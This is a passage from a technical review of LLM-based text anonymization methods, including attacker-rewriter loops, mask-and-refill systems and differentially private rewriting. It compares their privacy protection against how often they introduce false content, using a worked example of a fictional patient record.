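The protection also weakens if an attacker can collect several posts by one person. If the system always picks a wrong job, a nurse will appear as a teacher, a driver and a cook but never as a nurse, so the attacker can infer her real job from its absence. Frikha and colleagues suggest drawing the job at random from all possible values, including the true one.

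### Rewriting the whole text once

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the document and ask for a version that nobody can trace. This can produce a rewrite like the flawed one of the Lund record, which mentions a single fall and dizziness. The model may reorder, merge or drop sentences, and no later step checks whether identifying clues remain or whether the new sentences are true.

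Li and colleagues tried two prompts on their 53 traceable interviews. The short one asked the model to remove sensitive information so that nobody could identify the interviewee, while keeping the insight. The detailed one told it to change only identifying parts, to generalize instead of inventing, and to add no new facts. Attackers still identified 11 to 18 of the 53 interviewees with the short prompt and 23 to 33 with the detailed one, depending on the attacking model. Telling the model to leave everything else intact apparently also preserved clues to the interviewees' identities. An organization that adds such instructions to make rewrites more faithful should test again whether people can be identified from them.

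A single pass can miss private facts even when the prompt lists them. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence together with the personal fact to hide. Student raters found that the fact was completely hidden in 49% of rewrites when the instruction was to delete it, and in 66% when the instruction was to make it vaguer. For rewrites by people, the figures were 82% and 81%, but quality control helped those results because the researchers accepted only about 48% of submissions.

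### Alternating an attacker and a rewriter

A loop like the one in *IncogniText* can also work without adding false information. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to infer eight attributes of the text's author, including age, sex, location and occupation, and explain its reasoning. A second model then removes or generalizes the clues the first one used. The loop ends when the first model can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

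This loop catches clues that masking leaves behind. In one synthetic post, a school principal in Cape Town praises Belgian beer and uses "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes" that is common in South Africa. Microsoft's Azure masking tool covered "Belgian", "afternoon" and "school" but left "yebo", and GPT-4 guessed South Africa. The loop replaced "yebo" with "indeed", and GPT-4 then guessed the United States, Canada and Australia. On 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 66.3% of the attributes correctly after masking with Azure, 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five.

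The rewriting prompt forbids invention and gives examples. "My husband and I" may become "my partner and I", or just "I", but not "my wife and I". A dog may not become a cat. For the Lund record, the attacker might point to the job and the city in the first round and to the month in the second, and the rewriter would broaden each in turn:

> A healthcare worker in her forties stopped taking an antidepressant after two falls.

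This rewrite is faithful, but the prompt is the only safeguard against an unfaithful one. In each round, both models see the current version, not the original. If the first round changes "two falls" to "a single fall", the second round treats the single fall as the source. The attacker won't detect the mistake, because its task is to infer who the author is. As with INTACT, a false statement can even help the text pass by misleading the attacker.

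An example from Staab and colleagues shows how repeated rewriting can change a stated reason. The writer of a synthetic post had "teased bangs because everything's bigger in Texas". After the first round, this read "big hair because everything's bigger where I'm from", which is broader but true. After the second, it read "a certain style because that was the trend". The writer does blame the fashions of the era elsewhere in the post, but gave Texas as the reason for the hair. In a medical record, the same kind of edit would change the stated cause of a patient's fall.

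Human readers in the same study rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Legitimate generalization also lowers this score, so the decline doesn't prove that errors accumulate. It is still a reason to stop rewriting as soon as the text is private enough.

### Masking first, then refilling the gaps

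Li and colleagues' system, AURA, uses such a loop to decide which words to change, then rules out most of the choices the loop could otherwise make. AURA has three phases.

AURA's Phase 0 finds what is risky in each document. A model with web search tries to identify the person, and a model then turns the evidence used in that attempt into categories, such as research area or software used. AURA adds these to the eight attributes from Staab and colleagues' loop. It also makes a profile of what researchers would want to keep, including the speaker's experiences, feelings and reasoning.

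Phase 1 runs the loop for up to five rounds. A program then compares the final version with the original, marks every place where they differ, and cuts those places out of the original. The Lund record might now look like this:

> [BLANK], a [BLANK] in [BLANK], stopped taking sertraline [BLANK] after two falls.

Phase 2 fills the blanks. A model proposes four sets of replacements, and a program inserts each set into the original text. An attacker then scores how much personal information each version leaks, and an auditor counts the details that are still too specific. A third check scores how much useful content each version has lost. The system first sets aside versions with more than two overly specific details, then picks the one that leaks least. Useful content only decides between versions that leak equally. One result could be:

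> A woman in her forties, a healthcare worker in Norway, stopped taking sertraline in 2024 after two falls.

"After two falls" is safe here because the program copied it from the record. The refilling model also receives the original wording of each blank, with an instruction not to repeat it, so it doesn't have to guess what is missing. Li and colleagues attribute AURA's better privacy mainly to the wider list of risks from Phase 0, and its better content preservation to the refilling.

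The refilling model can still invent details inside the blanks. The prompt forbids claims "not implied by context", but a model might well treat dizziness as implied by a fall and an antidepressant, and none of the scores in Phase 2 directly penalizes an addition. If the loop in Phase 1 recast a whole sentence, the blank can cover all of it, which leaves the refilling model about as free there as in an ordinary rewrite.

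### Where an invention can occur

If a program can change only certain spans, it can invent details only there. In the court documents, annotators had marked about 11% of the text spans as identifying, so a reviewer with both versions could list every edit and check only those spans. When a model rewrites freely, it may introduce an error into any sentence, including one that never contained anything private. Li and colleagues found that Staab and colleagues' loop turned "I began doing computer simulations" into "computer simulations were conducted". The new sentence omits who did the work, although it isn't false, and a reviewer has to read it to notice the omission.

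This advantage depends on software copying the unmarked text. Prompting a model to make small changes does not guarantee that it will, because it still generates the whole document again. This is true even of Albanese and colleagues' substitution prompt, which instructs the model to replace words and do nothing else. INTACT and AURA insert replacements into the existing text, so everything between them stays unchanged.

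Automatic scores fit this reasoning. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, scored several methods for hallucination on two collections of Reddit-style text, with 1 as the best score:

| Method | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Azure masking | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| RUPTA, a rewriting method that weighs privacy against usefulness | 0.873 | 0.961 |
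| Dipper, a general paraphrasing model | 0.948 | 0.834 |

Masking gets a perfect score because it adds nothing. The loop comes close, and Shen and colleagues' rewriting method scored 1.000 and 0.998. That method first identifies what a text is meant to communicate, then removes only the personal clues that don't serve that purpose. So models that are free to rewrite can invent details, but they don't do it often. However, online comments are short, and a long case file gives a model many more chances to make mistakes.

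There is a good case for accepting some of that risk. Masking left "yebo" in the principal's post, and a list of names and places would not have caught it. Masks also make text hard to read. In Staab and colleagues' study, people rated the readability of Azure's output 0.38 on average and the loop's output 0.89. Huang and colleagues add that masks break grammar, so software that processes the text later may need adjusting. Rewriting is the better choice for an online discussion, where people want to write naturally and a small change of meaning does little harm.

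Staab and colleagues make an exception for legal documents and patient records, where they say readability matters less and traditional tools can ensure that the text has only been masked. The Lund record belongs in this group because its readers can tolerate awkward sentences but need the number of falls to be correct.

### Matching the method to the purpose

How to alter the text depends on which details readers will rely on. For statistics, categories have to mean the same thing in every record. INTACT chooses the level of detail separately for each document, so one pediatric nurse might become "a nurse" and another "an employee", and an analyst could not count both as nurses. Fixed categories, such as ten-year age bands and a standard list of occupations, avoid this problem.

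Training text should resemble the text the model will later process, which favors substitution. Albanese and colleagues trained a small model on altered chats to predict the sentiment of the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average error was 0.029 after substitution with their better model, compared with 0.417 after a method that deleted almost as much personal information. But sentiment doesn't depend on whether details such as order numbers are right, whereas a model that has to learn about doses needs the real doses in its training text.

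People who study interviews closely need the speaker's tone and reasoning, but masks interrupt these and free rewriting may change them. Filling small masked gaps with new text preserves more of both. Invented details are least acceptable in a court judgment or a medical case report, because people read it as a factual account of one person.

| Purpose | Method to start with | Main thing to watch for |
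|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Generalization, with the same categories for every record | Changed numbers, and categories that differ between records |
| Model training | Consistent substitution of names and contact details | False doses, dates or counts that the model then learns |
| Qualitative reading | Masking and refilling | New reasons or feelings inside the refilled gaps |
| Publication of individual records | Masking and truthful generalization, with a person checking every edit | Ordinary phrases that still identify someone |

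## Rewriting under differential privacy

Testing a rewrite against attacks can show only that it resists those attacks. A better model or a newly published document could still expose Maria Lund next year. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much a rewrite can reveal, and the limit holds whatever an attacker knows or tries later. To meet it, a rewriting program has to choose its words partly at random, which can change facts in the text.

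### What the guarantee limits

Let M be a program that makes random choices, so that one document can lead to many different rewrites. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs:

> Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Swapping one input for its neighbor can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. This maximum factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

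What counts as a neighbor depends on the task. Two patient databases are usually neighbors if they differ by one record, so the other records help conceal each patient. A single document has no other records to conceal it, so the usual standard for rewriting, local differential privacy, treats any two documents as neighbors. With a small ε, any given rewrite must be almost as likely to result from an unrelated text, such as a recipe, as from the Lund record.

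Differential privacy is hard to combine with faithfulness. Suppose a patient has had between one and ten falls, and the rewrite always gives a number. If ε is 1, differential privacy limits the chance that the number is right, averaged over the ten possible counts, to e/(e + 9), or 23%. A program can avoid giving wrong numbers only by leaving the number out for every patient. So with a small ε, a rewrite can be reliably true only if it contains almost no specific details.

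### Drawing each word at random

Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, proposed a simple way to apply the guarantee to language models. Their method, DP-Prompt, asks a model to paraphrase a document and changes how the program draws each token:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The program clips the scores to a fixed range of width Δ. Scores above the range move down to its top, and scores below it move up to its bottom.
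3. The program divides each score by a number T, the temperature, and makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T). A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.
4. It draws a token, adds it to the rewrite and starts again.

Clipping makes the guarantee possible, because changing the document can then move a token's score by at most Δ. This changes e^(score/T) by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). A token's probability is this term divided by the sum of such terms over the vocabulary, which can also change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), so the privacy loss is at most ε = 2Δ/T per token and nε for a rewrite of n tokens. The proof also assumes that the model did not see the private documents in pretraining.

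Consider a rewrite of 200 tokens at T = 1, with a vocabulary of 32,000. If the width is 5, each token costs 10 and the whole rewrite costs 2,000. The best case for readability is that the model's favored word has the highest allowed score and the other 31,999 have the lowest. Even then, the favored word's chance is e⁵/(e⁵ + 31,999), or just under 0.5%. In 200 draws, the program would pick the favored word about once. The same calculation for other widths gives:

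| Width Δ | Highest possible chance of the favored word | ε per token | ε for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 41% | 20 | 4,000 |
| 15 | 99% | 30 | 6,000 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 100 | 20,000 |

Adjusting the temperature does not help, because both the privacy loss and the highest possible chance depend only on Δ/T. Fluent text therefore needs a privacy budget in the thousands. A budget of 2,000 gives a limit of e^2,000, an 869-digit number that is too large to rule out anything in practice. Actual leakage may be far below the limit, but the evidence for that has to come from testing with attacks, as it does for ordinary rewriting.

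Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, ran DP-Prompt at both of these widths on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. At T = 1, perplexity was 3.98 with a width of 50 and 26,279 with a width of 5, compared with 1.03 for paraphrasing without DP. They calculated it on the original documents, so it measures how well the altered probabilities predict the source's wording, not whether a rewrite is true. The sample outputs at width 5 are strings of unrelated words, symbols and bits of computer code.

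The readable setting gave little protection. In one attack, a program had to pick the real name, date or case number from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The program succeeded 63% of the time on paraphrases without DP. At T = 1, it succeeded 54% of the time with a width of 50 and 18% with a width of 5.

One sample rewrite, with a width of 50 and a lower temperature, still names the applicant. It also contains an impossible date, because the applicant is arrested in a 1995 investigation of a type of fraud that, in the same text, emerged in the 2000s. The text has both problems despite a formal privacy guarantee, with ε above 100,000 at this setting.

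In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) compared DP-Prompt with ordinary random sampling on blog posts, using the small model FLAN-T5-base. They trained an attacker on rewritten posts to recognize ten authors and scored it with F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into a number from 0 to 100. They also measured cosine similarity, an automatic estimate of how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical.

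| Rewriting method | Attacker's F1 | Similarity to the original | Perplexity of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 1.00 | 41 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 25 per token | 3 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 100 per token | 53 | 0.81 | 928 |
| Sampling from the three likeliest tokens, without DP | 50 | 0.79 | 837 |

The similarity and perplexity figures are averages over two sets of posts, and a separate model calculated perplexity from the rewrites. At an ε of 100 per token, which gives the total of 20,000 in the worked example, DP-Prompt did about as well as sampling with no privacy guarantee. Only the strictest setting protected authors well, and the text it produced was barely readable. Raising the temperature alone is not enough, because the formula for ε does not hold without clipping.

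### Protecting only marked details

DP-Fusion, a method by Thareja and colleagues, uses less of its privacy budget by protecting only the details that someone has marked as sensitive. For each new word, it calculates the model's probabilities twice, once with the marked details visible and once with them hidden. It then blends the two, using as much of the first as the privacy limit allows. Its rewrites had perplexities of about 1.43 to 1.46 at privacy budgets of 16 to 66.

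DP-Fusion's budgets aren't comparable with DP-Prompt's, because DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only marked text. If nobody marks "pediatric nurse", the rewrite may repeat it. At its strictest setting, DP-Fusion performed almost the same as a simpler procedure that deletes the marked details and paraphrases the rest. Perplexity was 1.46 for both, and the attack succeeded 26% of the time against DP-Fusion and 28% against the simpler procedure.

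Hiding details from the model can also produce a new kind of false statement, in which the model claims that the source lacks those details. In one DP-Fusion rewrite, the model wrote that the case number was not mentioned, although the original gives it in the first sentence. The model had little or no access to the number. A rewrite of the Lund record could likewise falsely state that "the date is unknown" instead of leaving out the date, which would be faithful.

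### Replacing words one at a time

In DP-Prompt, one wrong word can affect all the text after it, because the model predicts each word partly from the words already sampled. If "insulin" is sampled where the record has "sertraline", the model may go on to mention diabetes or blood sugar.

DP-MLM avoids this by using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) describes it as replacing tokens with the same kind of random selection that DP-Prompt uses. The program hides one word of the document, draws a replacement, and moves on to the next. If it predicts every replacement from the original text rather than the partly rewritten text, a bad draw doesn't affect later replacements. For example, if "sertraline"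 becomes "insulin", the program still predicts the next replacement from the original sentence about sertraline.

Errors that don't spread can still be serious. A fictional result for the Lund record might be "stopped taking insulin in March 2024 after three falls". Each replacement fits its position, so the sentence reads well, but the drug and the number of falls are wrong. Because the program draws each replacement separately, it may change "two falls" in one sentence and leave "both falls" in the next. It also replaces words one for one, so it can't omit a doubtful detail or restructure a sentence to be less specific.

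Adding noise to individual words can change the facts in a text. Madlib, an older method, adds noise to a numerical representation of each word and outputs a word near the result. Utpala and colleagues print Madlib's version of a restaurant review. In the original, a cocktail costs $8 instead of the usual $12. In Madlib's version, the prices are $9 and $14, and the tuna appetizer is a dessert. The surrounding words are so garbled that a reader would distrust the whole review, but a more fluent method could make the same substitutions without giving readers that reason to doubt them.

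### Repairing noisy text

An organization can give the noisy text to a second language model and ask for clean prose without weakening the privacy guarantee. Under a rule called post-processing, if M satisfies ε-DP, then so does any further computation on M's output that doesn't use the source again. Such a computation can't reveal more about the source than the noisy text already does.

The same condition prevents the second model from checking facts. If a DP method turns the Lund record into "a nurse stopped taking window in March after nine falls", the repair model will detect that "window" is wrong and may replace it with "ibuprofen", a common drug. Nothing in the sentence marks "nine falls" as an error. The result has one new error and one old one, without the odd word that would have alerted a reader.

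If the clinic generates repaired drafts, checks each against the record, and releases the first that correctly says "two falls", its choice of draft depends on the record, so the original ε no longer describes the release. The clinic may still decide that the accuracy justifies the privacy loss, but it has to account for the extra information the selection reveals or stop claiming the original guarantee.

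In *Just Rewrite It Again*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) ran 100,000 public web texts through a DP method and trained FLAN-T5-large to turn the noisy versions back into the originals. They gave a more advanced version further training on reviews, then applied the models to noisy reviews from Yelp and Trustpilot.

The extra training brought the text closer to the original in most cases. For Yelp reviews rewritten with DP-Prompt at ε = 137 per token, similarity was 0.23 before repair, 0.19 after the basic repair and 0.38 after the advanced one. An attacker trained on unaltered reviews also became worse at recognizing the authors, with its F1 falling from 18 to 9 after the advanced repair.

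A model trained on thousands of restaurant reviews can make a damaged review more similar to the original by adding common details, such as friendly staff. Higher similarity therefore doesn't mean that the repair recovered the lost facts. Meisenbacher and Matthes name the loss of factual accuracy as a concern and leave it to later research.

### Exchanging facts and joining them up

DP-ST, the method from Meisenbacher and colleagues, makes a fluent rewrite out of exchanged facts. It starts from about 13.4 million short statements taken from public web pages, each with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Mark Zuckerberg, founded, Facebook". A program sorts these triples into groups with similar meanings. To rewrite a document, DP-ST does the following:

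1. It extracts the document's own triples and drops everything else.
2. For each one, it finds the group of public triples with the closest meaning.
3. It draws a replacement from that group at random, with higher probabilities for more similar triples.
4. A language model turns the replacements into a text without seeing the original.

The probability of each replacement is proportional to e^(ε × similarity/2), where ε is the privacy budget for the triple being replaced. If a document's total budget of 200 is split evenly over ten triples, each gets 20, and a public triple with a similarity of 0.9 is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.6. If the total budget is 20, it is only 1.35 times as likely, so the draw is close to uniform within the group, which contains about 67 triples on average under the finest grouping.

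In one example from the paper, a customer's review says they enjoyed making a photo album, added captions and were proud of the finished books. DP-ST replaced "I enjoyed experience" with a triple about a great experience for a young person, and the final text repeats that claim, although the original review mentions no young person.

In a second example, someone describes an unwanted thought about harming another person. Two of the randomly drawn replacement triples were roughly "I realized I was going" and "I was dragged for now". The language model joined them into a story in which the writer was going somewhere and "now I'm being dragged there". In a clinical file, that sentence could read as a report of violence.

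DP-ST was the only method in the comparison whose average privacy gain outweighed its loss of usefulness. The usefulness tests covered coherence, similarity and, for reviews, sentiment, but did not count false claims. DP-ST's privacy guarantee is also weaker than that of standard local differential privacy, because it hides a triple only among others in the same group. If the program finds no triples in a document, it returns the document unchanged, so organizations using DP-ST need to catch such cases before release.

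### Training a model to write synthetic records

A hospital can also apply DP earlier, by training a model on thousands of records under DP and having it write synthetic records instead of rewriting each real one. A rewrite of the Lund record stands in for that record, so "three falls" is an error. A synthetic patient doesn't correspond to anyone and can have three falls without misreporting a real person. The synthetic records still need to be accurate about overall patterns, such as how often patients on sertraline fall, and about any medical facts they state.

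In ordinary training, each passage adjusts the model a little. Under DP, the training program limits the size of each passage's adjustment, adds the adjustments together, and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee then covers everything the model writes. It usually includes a second number, δ, a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. The guarantee protects only the unit whose adjustment the program limits. If that unit is a passage, a patient whose history fills ten passages has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

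Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a model trained this way often writes false statements instead of leaving out the rare facts it has not learned. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were too recent for the model's original training data. They then gave the model each title, had it write an article, and used a program to check every atomic claim against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the real article supported.

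| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Accuracy fell as the privacy budget shrank, although almost all of the drop on science articles came with the first reduction. On AI articles, fine-tuning without DP added 4.8 percentage points to the original model's accuracy, while fine-tuning with ε = 16 added 0.9. With ε = 8, accuracy was slightly below the original model's, but the difference could be due to chance. DP therefore seems to have kept the model from learning new facts more than it damaged what the model already knew.

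A further test supports this reading, since fine-tuning with DP left GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining essentially intact. On 250 Wikipedia articles from its original training data, the model scored 30.4% after fine-tuning without DP, 29.5% with ε = 16 and 30.6% with ε = 8.

The private models still wrote nearly as much when they lacked knowledge. For AI articles, they made 10.2 to 10.6 claims per response, compared with 11.1 without DP. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system, the model trained without DP correctly called it a model but got its use wrong. Both private models described a video game, and one repeatedly mentioned the game's two types of enemies.

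On science articles, the share of false claims that recurred in at least two responses on the same topic rose from 23% without DP to 28% with DP at ε = 8. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that abstains when two answers disagree, but it would miss errors that both answers repeat.

### Human ratings and a model trained privately from the start

Human raters found a larger difference between the two models than the automatic scoring did. Ramesh and colleagues had five computer science graduate students rate claims about 30 AI topics, two per claim. On the 15 topics where both models had scored at least 50% automatically, the raters found support in the source for 54% of claims from the model without DP and 32% from the model with ε = 16. On the 15 topics where both had scored lower, the figures were 19% and 9%.

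The raters also judged whether claims were true, regardless of what the source said. For the higher-scoring topics, they rated 51% of claims true without DP and 43% with it. For the lower-scoring topics, they rated 18% true without DP and 17% with it. Thirty topics is a small sample, but the ratings suggest that the automatic scores understate how much DP reduces the claims' support in the source.

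GPT-J used DP only in the last stage of training. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model, used it throughout pretraining, with ε = 2. The program found support for 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims on AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3, a Google model of about the same size trained without DP. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have been trained on the articles.

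This comparison can't isolate the effect of DP, because Gemma 3 was also trained on different data. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data, scored 49.4% and 50.3%, but it is twice as large. Both models trained without DP scored well above VaultGemma, so DP probably accounts for much of the gap, though its share is uncertain.

### Flattened probabilities and facts that recur

DP training spreads a model's probabilities more evenly over possible next tokens. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability at each step, and the number was higher for private models. If the correct word is "two" and a model gives it a 90% chance without DP, this flattening moves some of that 90% to wrong numbers.

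Flattening did not always lead to more errors. It also happened on articles from GPT-J's original training data, where accuracy barely changed and the private and ordinary models still mostly favored the same words. On the new articles, the two models' sets of likely words overlapped less, which fits the idea that probability had moved to wrong alternatives.

To isolate the effect of noise, the researchers built a simple model of statements about who ate what and where, like the lunches in Kalai and Vempala's theory. Only 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements were true. When they added random noise to the model's word counts, as DP requires, the share of false statements rose steadily with the amount of noise. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows a badly calibrated model to make fewer errors, and giving extra weight to known facts did reduce errors modestly. Noise also made calibration worse,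 but it increased errors because it gave probability to combinations absent from the model's training data.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

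| Privacy budget | Appearances per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| No DP | 1 |
| ε = 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| ε = 30 | 60 |
| ε = 13 or less | Not learned even at 60 |

Sixty appearances per pass add up to 900 over the training run. A version of GPT-2 without pretraining needed 30 per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at stricter budgets. These thresholds come from a small model and a tiny artificial data set, so they can't be used to estimate how many hospital records must mention a side effect before a modern model learns it. They do show that a fact can appear too rarely for a private model to learn it, even when it is far too common to identify anyone.

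Differential privacy is meant to keep the model from learning about Maria Lund's two falls. But it may also keep the model from learning a drug interaction that appears in 40 patients' records, even though no single patient needs that interaction kept secret. The model may then write a more familiar interaction in its place.

### How far the findings carry over to rewriting

The fine-tuning results depend partly on the statistical test and the checking model. The drop at ε = 16 on AI articles was significant when the researchers counted every response separately, but not when they compared the worst response for each topic. When they replaced the checking model with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the gap on science articles was between one and about four points at the two lowest temperatures tested and almost vanished at the two highest. With a small Llama model as the checker, the gap appeared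 at every temperature.

GPT-J dates from 2021, and VaultGemma is small by current standards. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain could reduce the false claims, but the study did not test this. It did test a method that adds less noise to the parts of the model that seem most important. The method did not help overall, and the researchers found that its privacy proof appears incomplete.

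The larger difference is that GPT-J had to write articles from memory, and even without DP most of its claims about AI topics were unsupported. As with recall benchmarks, these percentages are not error rates for rewriting. A study by Joo and colleagues, cited by Ramesh and colleagues, is a closer parallel. Models answered from retrieved documents while a DP method altered their word choice, and hallucinations increased. The explanation was again flattened probabilities, which made it easier for what the models remembered to override the retrieved text.

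### What the guarantee says about truth

A DP guarantee does not indicate whether the output is true. A program that always returns "A man of sixty recovered from bird flu" has an ε of 0, the strongest guarantee possible, because its output never depends on the input document. That output is false of the Lund record in every detail. A program that always returns "A person received medical care" also has an ε of 0, and its output is true of every patient in the clinic.

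No value of ε can distinguish these two programs, because the definition of differential privacy compares outputs with each other, not with the facts. An organization that releases text under DP therefore needs to report both ε and the number of false claims in the text, which has to be measured separately. It also needs to state whether ε covers a word, a document or a person.

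## How often rewriting adds false content, and what the errors look like

Published rates of false content in privacy rewriting vary too widely to rely on any single one. For example, when one model attacks a text and another rewrites it in a loop, a model judging the results gave scores above 0.99 for avoiding hallucination. Human raters found 81% of the loop's passages free of false information in one study, but gave it a score of 0.42 in another. The studies used different texts and questions, and sometimes sampled as few as 16 passages.

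### Ratings of rewritten interviews

Li and colleagues recruited 92 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the answers of the 59 who passed quality checks. Each rater saw an interview passage next to its rewrite, with new wording highlighted in yellow, and answered whether the rewrite introduced any false information. Removed details, rephrasing and "correct broader statements" counted as acceptable, so raters had no reason to penalize vagueness.

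Li and colleagues took the raters' most common answer for each of 150 pairs and dropped the 28 pairs on which raters split evenly. Raters judged 106 of the remaining 122 passages (86.9%) faithful. The researchers describe this figure in one place as a pooled result and in another as the score of AURA, their mask-and-refill system. If it is AURA's score, the faithful share of all 150 passages could be anywhere from 71% to 89%, depending on how many of the tied passages contained something false. Passages that divide raters are probably less faithful than average. If half of them were unfaithful, the share would be 80%.

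The researchers sampled only 16 passages for each of three other methods. The table shows these ratings next to the number of interviewees that GPT-5.1 with web search could still identify.

| Method | Passages rated faithful | 95% confidence interval | Still identifiable, of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 106 of 122 (87%) | 80% to 92% | 2 to 8, depending on the version |
| Attack-and-rewrite loop | 13 of 16 (81%) | 54% to 96% | 11 |
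| Single rewrite, detailed prompt | 11 of 16 (69%) | 41% to 89% | 24 |
| Single rewrite, short prompt | 8 of 16 (50%) | 25% to 75% | 12 |

The intervals account for chance in the sampling of passages, but AURA's interval omits the uncertainty from the ties. Samples of 16 are too small to rank the other three methods. If the loop and the short prompt were equally faithful, a gap as large as 13 against 8 would still occur about one time in seven. The short prompt's result is still worrying, because even at the favorable end of its interval, a quarter of its passages would contain something false.

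These rates are also for short excerpts. If 87% of passages are faithful and errors occur independently, an interview made up of ten such passages would have only about a 25% chance of being faithful throughout.

The yellow highlighting probably helped raters find invented words, but it marked only insertions and replacements. If a rewrite dropped the word "not", the highlighting would not have shown the deletion.

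### Faithfulness and privacy together

The detailed prompt, which forbade new facts, did somewhat better on faithfulness than the short one, with 11 passages against 8, but that difference could easily be chance. It also left twice as many people identifiable, 24 against 12. This difference is firmer because it comes from the same 53 interviews and was about as large with two other attacking models. Repeating an attack on the same day changed the outcome for at most 2 of 17 interviews.

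AURA had both the highest share of faithful passages and the fewest identifiable people, so privacy and faithfulness don't always conflict. However, its lead over the loop in faithfulness could easily be due to chance.

A rewrite can score well on retained content and still contain false statements. Li and colleagues listed facts about each interviewee's background and facts about how that person used AI, and combined them into 4,758 pairs. A model judged which facts a reader could still recover from each rewrite, and a pair counted as preserved only if both of its facts were recoverable. The short prompt preserved 87.0% of the pairs, compared with 69.4% to 76.1% for the versions of AURA, yet raters found something false in half of the short prompt's sampled passages.

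DP-MLM, which replaces words at random, preserved 55.2% of the pairs at a privacy budget of 100 per token, compared with 66.3% for the loop. GPT-5.1 identified 11 people after either method. At a budget of 10, the attackers identified nobody, but no pairs survived. The raters did not check DP-MLM's output for false content, so its error rate in these interviews is unknown.

### Ratings of biographies and chatbot prompts

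*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) reports a human study on 100 texts of two other kinds: biographies of notable people and prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. Seven annotators from the researchers' own organization judged the rewrites, with at least three judging each output, and they did not know which model had produced it. They answered yes or no to whether the rewrite avoided adding facts, details or events that the original did not support, apart from masks and placeholders. The score is the average share of yes answers.

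The researchers' method has a model revise its own rewriting instructions over many trials and keeps the versions that score best on privacy and usefulness. The result, listed in the table as the "optimized prompt", ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that an organization can host itself.

| Method | Avoids unsupported additions | Preserves the main meaning | Private enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with OpenPII | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
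| Optimized prompt | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Hand-written prompt, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| DP-Prompt | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| RUPTA, GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Attack-and-rewrite loop, GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The score of 0.84 for masking is oddly low, because masking adds almost nothing to a text and should score close to 1. It suggests that annotators objected to about 16% of the masked texts. Some of those objections may have been fair, for instance if a label gave the wrong type of detail, but most were probably mistakes.

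A rough correction assumes that annotators wrongly object to 16% of clean texts, whatever the method, and catch every real addition. A method's score is then 0.84 times the share of its rewrites that are clean. Under these assumptions, the loop's score of 0.42 means that half of its rewrites were clean. The corrected share is 83% for RUPTA, 95% for the hand-written prompt and 96% for the optimized prompt. If annotators missed some real additions, all of these shares are too high.

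With 100 texts, chance can move a score near 0.8 by about 0.08 in either direction, so the study can't show that either prompt adds more false content than masking does. That is encouraging for carefully prompted models, but it fits poorly with the 69% for the detailed prompt in the interview study. That figure comes from only 16 passages, though. The loop's result is too low for chance to explain.

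DP-Prompt's score of 0.78 is less impressive than it seems. Annotators thought that only 8% of its outputs could still serve their purpose, and text that garbled seldom contains a claim clear enough to be called false. The loop's output is more likely to mislead someone. Annotators gave it 0.82 for preserving the main meaning, so its additions mostly came in texts that otherwise read like the original.

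### Why the results for one method disagree

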